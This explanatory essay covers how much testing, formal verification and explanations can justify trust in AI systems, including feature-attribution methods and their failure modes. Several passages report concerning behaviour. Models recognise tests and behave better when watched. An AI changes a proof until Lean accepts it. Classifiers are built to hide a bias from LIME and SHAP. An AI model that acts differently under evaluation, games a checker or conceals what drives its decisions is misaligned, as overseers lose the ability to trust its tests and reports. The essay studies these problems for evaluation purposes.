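Mathematicians can now check far harder results in much the same way. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof sets out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, usually so that a computer can check it. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from Lean's rules. A proof that passes is just as strong even if an unreliable model found it.

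Hales's list of theorems with formal proofs includes a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's models proved that a solution can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid, and mathematicians were debating the result in autumn 2026. Because Lean checked the proof, people can accept the theorem without trusting the models, but someone still has to read how the Lean code defines a solution, a permitted force and a blow-up to confirm that it is the theorem people had in mind.

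Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch specification risk. Small mismatches are easy to miss, because a formula that looks right on paper may mean something else in Lean. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers.

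Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean may change an argument until the checker accepts it. The Lean proof still proves the formal statement, but it does not show that the written proof is correct if the two differ. The paper also proves that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though this does not prevent an expert from checking a particular statement.

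OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. About 45% came with Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog where mathematicians write about learning Lean. The post argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that readers should run some tests before accepting code written by AI. It also mentions a past bug that affected Lean's soundness, its guarantee against accepting false proofs.

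Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. He is right that some trust remains, but it is now trust in Lean rather than in the language model. People wrote Lean's checking rules and other people can read them, which allows a process-based trust in Lean that isn't possible for the language model.

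Few outputs are as easy to check as a proof. Checking a summary of a 400-page contract may mean reading the contract, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A prediction that a patient will be safe at home for the next month takes a month to check. Checking can replace trust only if it takes less work than doing the task and finishes before a mistake does harm.

### How much a clean record proves

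When people cannot check each output, they need to know how much a record can tell them. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

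When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1% (the rule of three). If the true rate were higher, 3,000 trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

A failure rate of 0.1% may be excellent for a film recommender and poor for a system that controls a power station. A system with that rate, used 1,000 times a day, will fail about once a day. To support a limit of one failure in a million uses, testers would need three million trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a day. A single failure in n trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

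The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 300 questions and ask each in ten slightly different ways, they have 3,000 results. But a model that can answer a question in one wording can probably answer it in the other nine, so the evidence may be worth little more than 300 trials. The upper limit would then be closer to 1%.

### When the cases change

The rule of three also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the tests. Suppose a network is right on 98% of common cases and 70% of rare ones. If 95% of cases are common, its overall accuracy is

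0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%

Then a hospital starts using it in a specialist clinic, where only 60% of cases are of the common kind:

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 70% = 86.8%

The network has not changed at all, but its error rate has risen from 3.4% to 13.2%, nearly four times as high.

The hospital could have predicted this without process information if it had kept separate scores for the two kinds of case. But that takes a lot of data. A test of 3,000 cases at the original mix would include only 150 rare ones, so even a perfect score on those could not show that the failure rate was below 2%. The hospital would also need to know which cases to count separately. If the network does worse on images from one model of scanner, nobody will keep a separate score for that scanner until someone suspects a problem with it.

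Shortcut learning makes such groups hard to guess. A system learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an older project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, and logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, had 0.77. The AUC, a measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

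The project team nevertheless chose logistic regression. Another program had learned readable rules from the same data, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved lives. The team worried that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and would lead doctors to send these patients home.

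London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care, and anyone who knew how the hospitals treated asthma could have seen the problem. This is a good reply, but it relies on knowledge of the data instead of knowledge of the model. More testing on the hospitals' records would not have supplied either, because the asthma pattern made the predictions more accurate on those records. Caruana's team also found that a more advanced readable model scored about 0.86 on the pneumonia data, slightly above a less readable method. This supports Rudin's view that people do not always have to sacrifice accuracy to get a readable model.

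In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a more obvious set of shortcuts in neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the same sources as the training data, but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. The networks had used cues such as text markers on the X-rays and the position of patients' shoulders, which differed between the collections of positive and negative images. Setting aside part of the training data for testing did not expose the problem, because those images contained the same cues.

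### When a model recognises a test

Testing a language model can change the behaviour being measured. In about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested, according to the system card, a safety report Anthropic published with the model in September 2025. Counting remarks misses any recognition that a model does not put into words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, also describes how researchers measured this unspoken awareness inside the model. In a further experiment, they inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested.

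Researchers had tried a similar experiment on Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

To see how this weakens a record, suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share a of the trials. Only the remaining trials say anything about how it behaves at other times, so the rule of three becomes

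p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − a))

If the model recognises 13% of 3,000 clean trials as tests, the upper limit rises only from 0.1% to about 0.115%. If it recognises 90%, the limit rises to 1%. This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every trial. But testers often invent unusual scenarios to see whether a model will do something dangerous, and these may be the easiest to recognise. There might then be almost no informative trials of the behaviour that matters most, however many trials are run.

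### Questions that sort uses

Whether a use needs process information depends mainly on four questions. The first is whether someone can check every output in time and with little effort. If so, the other three are unnecessary. If not, the second question is whether the cases, the equipment and the system will stay close to those in the tests. An update can suddenly make a language model differ from the one tested, even if its users and their questions stay the same.

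The third question is whether failures are rare and costly. After 3,000 clean trials, a failure rate of 0.1% is still plausible. If each failure costs $10, the expected loss is at most about one cent per use, but if each costs $10 million, it could be $10,000. Running enough trials to bring that down to an acceptable level may be impractical. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by almost every measure, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because the model was so capable.

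Finally, someone may have to justify the decision to the person it affects. A track record can show that a lender's system is usually right, but an applicant may also be entitled to know that it did not use her religion.

| Use | Can someone check the output in time? | Are conditions stable? | Are failures rare and costly? | Must someone justify the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof for Lean to check | Yes, once someone has read the formal statement | Not important | No | No |
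| Sorting parcels by handwritten postcode | Not each one | Mostly | No | Rarely |
| Reading scans at a new hospital | Only with a second reader | No | Yes | Yes, to the patient |
| Ranking patients for kidneys | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes, to patients and the public |
| Letting an AI agent run a company's servers | Only some actions | No | Yes | Yes, to the owners |

The Post Office can rely on the parcel sorter's record, because it can count misdirected parcels and tolerate a few. The hospital could do without some process information if it tested the network on its own scans and kept a second reader. The company's agent is a harder case, because it may meet situations that no tester thought of and do serious damage before anyone notices. If the company cannot get process information that survives testing, it can still restrict what the agent is allowed to do, require a person's approval for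 irreversible actions, or release it in stages.

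## Telling process information from an appearance of understanding

A hospital that wants process information about a scan-reading network can usually get something that looks like it. The supplier might provide a heat map that highlights part of each scan, or a paragraph of reasons for each reading. These count as process information only if they accurately describe how the network produced the reading and help doctors predict how it will read other scans. Doctors cannot judge this by whether an explanation sounds sensible, because a false explanation can be as clear and medically reasonable as a true one.

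### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind an output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A program that learns to imitate human explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that cites his past convictions. If the prediction was based on his address, the judge may accept it because of convictions that played no part in it.

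An explanation can also be faithful but useless. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but people can predict hardly anything from them.

People's opinions of an explanation are poor evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg note that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. When Chen and colleagues asked people to rate explanations from two language models, the ratings barely correlated (0.012) with how well the explanations predicted the models' other answers.

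Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for medical questions.

### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose doctors trust an accurate network because it has a polished interface. Their trust may happen to match its accuracy, but it is unwarranted, because they would trust the network just as much if an update made it worse and left the interface unchanged.

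This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The more their trust rises or falls with the system's quality, the more of it is warranted. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are underdeveloped.

They also divide warranted trust by its source. Extrinsic trust comes from a system's behaviour, as shown by test results, its record in use or an expert's opinion. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. The person must understand the system's true reasoning, and that reasoning must match the person's idea of how to do the task well. These conditions roughly correspond to understandability and suitability, which Lee and See combined under "process". A patient who can follow every branch of a small decision tree still has no intrinsic trust in it if he doesn't know what a good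 diagnosis should depend on.

An unfaithful explanation cannot support intrinsic trust, however well the reader understands it. Four tests help show whether an explanation is faithful and useful.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause test | Changes the cause that the explanation names | The output changes as expected | The output stays the same |
| Counterfactual test | Asks people to predict outputs for edited inputs, with and without the explanation | People predict clearly better with it | They do no better, or do worse |
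| Omission test | Changes things that the explanation leaves out | The output rarely changes | The output often changes |
| Error test | Compares explanations of right and wrong outputs | People can spot many of the wrong ones | Both kinds look equally good |

### Changing the named cause

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a pass. They asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" may have caused the error.

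The researchers renamed the two parameters to "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic. Gemma had made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original program, but in only 1 of 30 responses to the edited one. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

Testers should repeat the test because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. They should also keep the edit as small as possible. If a tester deletes a whole paragraph to remove one phrase, the loss of any other part of the paragraph might explain the result.

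A failed test is less conclusive when an output has two sufficient causes. A lending network might refuse anyone who has a low income or a recent default. If an applicant has both, raising her income will not change the refusal, even though her low income was enough to cause it. The tester has to remove the default first, then vary her income.

### Predicting edited cases

Chen and colleagues developed a version of the counterfactual test for language models. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it is not. The explanation was coherent, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how the model would answer a closely related question.

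Chen and colleagues measure an explanation's precision, the share of predictions people make from it that are correct, and its generality, the variety of cases it lets people predict. To check the method, they had a model explain answers it would not have chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect very bad explanations.

High precision may still owe little to the explanation if the cases are easy to guess. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare predictions made with and without it. They calculate

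gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers.

In an invented example, a network refuses a loan application, and the bank makes 40 edited versions of it, changing details such as income, debts and time in the current job. Three similar groups of readers see the original application and the refusal, then predict the network's decision on each edited version. The first group gets no explanation. The second gets a faithful explanation, that the network refuses people who have changed jobs recently unless their debts are very small. The third gets a plausible but unfaithful one, that the applicant's income was too low.

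| Explanation | Average correct predictions | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 40 | 60% | – |
| Only sounds good | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 6.25% |
| Faithful | 34 of 40 | 85% | 62.5% |

The faithful explanation's gain is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. The other explanation adds one correct prediction, which could easily be luck, because someone with a 60% chance of being right on each case will often score three above or below the expected 24 out of 40.

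The choice of cases can decide the result. If 36 of the 40 edits left the refusal unchanged, a reader could score 90% by always predicting a refusal, so the bank needs a reasonable mix of outcomes. Mayne and colleagues also warn against unrealistic cases and cases so remote that they test something else. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The explanation does not include the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, so a reader could not use it to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a bill.

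To keep cases realistic, Mayne and colleagues use existing records that differ from the original in at most two features. But ordinary records may not expose a false explanation, such as one that cites income when the lending network depended on postcodes. Testers need some cases in which income and postcode don't vary together, even if such applicants are rare.

Testers should also score people's predictions instead of asking how confident they feel. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised 28 people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

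### Looking for causes left out

An explanation may cite a real cause and omit a more important one. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which violated that principle. The explanation had not mentioned gender.

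Each choice came from a single response, so some of the difference could be random. A tester would need to run both versions repeatedly, as Karvonen and colleagues did, to find out how often gender changes the answer.

Nobody can test for everything an explanation might leave out. The most useful factors to test are those that must not affect the decision, such as an applicant's religion, and shortcuts that have misled similar systems. For instance, a hospital can cover the text markers on its X-rays, because networks have used such markers to detect COVID-19. If the readings stay the same, the hospital has ruled out one omission, but others may remain.

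### Comparing right and wrong outputs

An explanation helps a doctor decide whether to accept a reading only if it looks different when the reading is wrong. Suppose a network makes 100 readings, of which 10 are wrong. If the explanations all look equally good and the doctor accepts 90% of both the correct and the wrong readings, she accepts 81 correct readings and 9 wrong ones, so the error rate among accepted readings is still 10%. If the explanations allow her to reject seven of the wrong readings while still accepting 81 correct ones, she accepts only 3 wrong readings, and the error rate falls to about 3.6%.

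To run the error test, the hospital needs scans with known diagnoses and doctors who do not know the diagnoses. The test should include plenty of wrong readings, because a sample of 100 with only 10 errors provides little evidence of how well doctors can spot them.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The map would improve users' decisions by warning them of errors, but it would fail the cause test because it would not show what the model had responded to.

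A faithful explanation can also fail the error test. If a clerk types an applicant's income incorrectly, a lending network may apply a good rule to the wrong figure. The explanation will look normal, so the error will go unnoticed unless someone checks the figure.

### Why people feel they understand

People often overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

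Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them than before. They had overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found this overestimation again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total.

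One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not about radio waves. A person who uses a chatbot every day may similarly feel that they know how it works. Asking them to predict its answers to edited questions shows them how much they don't know, much as writing an explanation did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants.

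Even an explanation that adds no information can be persuasive. In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages, 60% agreed to a plain request and 94% agreed when she added that she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when her reason was that she had to make copies, which they already knew. When she had 20 pages, this empty reason worked no better than giving none. People may pay more attention to reasons when agreeing is more inconvenient.

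*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with a nutrition app. Thirty people chose meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw empty ones (for example, that the algorithm needed the mother's details because it required them), and a third saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and the system's level of certainty.

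| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups were small, and every participant had a background in IT. The app was also a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the detailed explanations did not describe a real process, yet they still raised trust.

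The effect is not universal. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. People who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none. Implausible explanations can also make people trust a system too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

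### Whether human experts would pass

Human experts might fail these tests too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Their explanations would have failed the omission test, because nobody cited position as a reason and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

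Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who heard a situation described often guessed the same reasons participants gave. The participants were probably drawing on common beliefs about what influences people, in which case their explanations would add little in a counterfactual test. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can be right about their reasons when the real cause is obvious.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence that human decisions are opaque to argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. This may be partly because people wrongly believe they understand human decisions. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues trace the demand for transparent algorithms to this illusion of understanding.

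Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument that, because opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion does not follow, because equally opaque decision-makers can carry different risks. A hospital may not know how a doctor reaches a diagnosis, but it has long experience of the mistakes doctors make. A network may fail on cases that every doctor finds easy, and hospitals that use copies of it will all get the same errors. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* likewise defends higher standards of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

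Networks are also easier to test than people. A bank can run a fixed copy of its network on thousands of edited applications, whereas a loan officer would soon notice that she was seeing the same applicant. Because this evidence is easy to collect, it is reasonable to ask for it.

Zerilli and colleagues' argument is more persuasive when the bank has to choose between the network and its loan officers. If the network's explanations fail the tests, handing the decisions back to the officers will not necessarily give the bank better process information. The bank should compare the officers' record with the network's and ask whose mistakes someone is more likely to catch.

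## Testing an explanation of a single prediction

A bank that wants process information about its lending network will often start with feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. For a refused application, a recent default might score −0.4 and a steady job +0.1. Programs can produce these scores for almost any model, often within minutes.

### How programs compute attributions

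Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model near one case with a much simpler one. To explain why a network classed an email as spam, LIME makes thousands of copies of the email with random words missing and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model, a sum with one coefficient per word, by choosing the coefficients that minimise

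Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the network's output for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. LIME keeps only a few words so that people can read the result. For pictures, it greys out patches instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and his co-authors warn that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the network is far from linear even near the case.

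Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to build SHAP. A feature's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where M is the number of features, the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output given only the features in S. In other words, imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value is the average change in the output when feature i arrives. The values for all the features add up to the difference between the output for this case and the baseline output.

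Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the output over values the feature might have had. SHAP software often draws these values from other people's records regardless of the remaining features, which can create impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

Gradient saliency maps, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes for image networks, colour each pixel according to how much a tiny change in it would alter the score for a label such as "husky". Integrated gradients, a later method, adds up these sensitivities along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the picture. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin objects that a map shows which parts of a picture a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, a picture's map of the evidence for "Siberian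 husky" looks almost the same as its map for "flute".

### Two loan models with the same explanation

Suppose one model approves a loan only if the applicant's income is high and her debt is low, and another approves it if either is true. The table shows their decisions, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

| Applicant | "And" model | "Or" model |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt (the baseline) | 0 | 0 |
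| High income, high debt | 0 | 1 |
| Low income, low debt | 0 | 1 |
| High income, low debt | 1 | 1 |

Consider an applicant with a high income and low debt. There are two orders in which to add her features to the baseline. In the "and" model, her income changes nothing if it comes first and changes a refusal into an approval if it comes second:

φ(income) = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

In the "or" model, her income secures the approval if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second:

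φ(income) = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

By the same calculation, her low debt also gets 0.5 in both models. But if she takes out a large car loan, the "and" model will refuse her and the "or" model will still approve her. Both attributions are correct averages, but averaging hides whether approval requires both features or just one. The explanation would fail the counterfactual test, because a reader who saw only two scores of 0.5 could not predict the decision on the edited application.

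LIME's scores depend on how it weights the cases. If it weights all four kinds of applicant equally, it also gives each feature 0.5 in both models. If the weight halves for every feature that differs from the applicant's, each feature gets about 0.67 in the "and" model and 0.33 in the "or" model. The larger score is a correct sign that the approval is more fragile, but few readers could work out either model's rule from the scores. Anyone who can run the model can enter the same applicant with a high debt and see whether the decision changes.

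### Maps that ignore the network

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing image networks' weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which highlights broader regions. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised.

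With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Someone judging by eye could easily have thought the map still explained the network.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

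A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showed that the result depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network. Failing the test on one set of images therefore does not rule out a method for every use. Passing is also only weak evidence in a method's favor, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what the network did with the image.

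### Attributions that hide a bias

A dishonest developer can also exploit the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP create. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that classified real records solely by a sensitive feature, such as a defendant's race or a loan applicant's sex, but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked artificial. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly tested the harmless rule and usually attributed the decisions to an innocuous feature, although SHAP was harder to fool.

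A regulator who relied on these attributions might approve a system that discriminated against every real applicant. She could make the trick harder by comparing the system's decisions on pairs of real applicants who differ in little besides race.

### Methods that disagree

Honest developers may still find that several methods explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attributions. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

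The researchers then compared six methods on eight models and four data sets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of only 0.001 across pixels. Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

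Explanation methods can disagree without any of them having miscalculated, because they may be measuring different things. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while a Shapley value averages over larger ones. But an applicant who asks whether she would have got the loan without the bankruptcy needs a single answer, and the bank can get it by running the model without the bankruptcy.

Even one method can give different answers after retraining. Suppose applicants' incomes and rents rise and fall together. One network may rely on income and another, equally accurate, on rent. A ranking that stays the same for both networks must be unfaithful to one of them or leave the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are related in this way. This may not matter to a hospital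 with one fixed network, but the hospital should repeat its tests after every update.

### What the impossibility theorem shows

The two models in the loan example were constructed to share an explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus the model's average output over a baseline, such as the training data. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

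The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case, with some of the baseline lying just outside the range of interest. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models includes models that behave in any chosen way near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet the second condition.

A model with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose it gives an applicant with an income of $40,000 a score of 0.7, and the average score over the baseline is 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The attribution is 0.2 whether the score is rising, falling or flat at $40,000, as long as the scores at incomes further away keep the average at 0.5.

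Now suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution whether the score is rising or falling. Let sensitivity be the chance that she correctly identifies a rising score, and specificity the chance that she correctly identifies a falling one. Taking the worst case over all the models, any rule she uses satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

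The theorem limits what an attribution can guarantee, but it does not show that attributions always mislead. If a model is linear, all the usual methods describe it correctly, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Real networks might also be simpler than the worst case. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, then checked whether attributions revealed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it.

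SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about whether a map can pick out a larger region.

The researchers recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. For instance, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would have a more than 90% chance of detecting whether a network is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark, provided the network's output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works best for narrow questions.

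### Credit for the wrong feature

Shapley values can also give no credit to the only feature that mattered. Suppose a shop's model charges members $1 for delivery whatever they buy, while non-members pay nothing on large orders and $4 on small ones. If the four kinds of customer are equally common, the average fee is $1.50. Take a member with a large order, who pays $1. The average fee is $1 among members and $0.50 among customers with large orders, so the Shapley values are

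φ(membership) = ½ × (1 − 1.50) + ½ × (1 − 0.50) = 0

φ(order size) = ½ × (0.50 − 1.50) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −0.50

Her membership fixed the fee and the size of her order made no difference, but the attributions make the opposite seem true. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models whose attributions mislead in the same way. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to the averages that SHAP uses for v(S), not to Shapley's formula, so a better choice of v(S) might fix the attributions.

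*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a different safeguard, a guarantee that a SHAP value stays nearly the same for all similar cases. Users can learn little about a model in general from a single SHAP value, but the guarantee makes it informative. It also requires the model to be stable, which developers can rarely promise.

### Attributions for language models

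Recent tests on language models have had mixed results. *ICE* (2026) tests attributions by removing words from the input and measuring how the output changes. The score expected by chance is 50%, and attributions scored below that in 18 of 56 combinations of model, English data set and method. Most of these failures came from gradient-based attributions, which gave the most weight to function words at the start of a sentence and ignored words relevant to the task.

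Scores also varied a lot between tasks. For Llama 3.2, attributions taken from attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words, scored 53.2% on film reviews and 86.4% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. These scores had almost no correlation with how well attributions matched people's views of which words were important.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, then changed each feature to measure its real effect. SHAP predicted the size of the effects modestly, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, but did not reliably predict their direction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that whether a method is judged faithful can depend on the task and the model. A bank therefore has to test a method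 on its own system.

### Using attributions to find faults

Developers can still learn a lot from an imperfect method if they treat its output as a lead to follow up. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of test posts, but LIME's explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The developers could check this without relying on LIME by counting the words in the training data.

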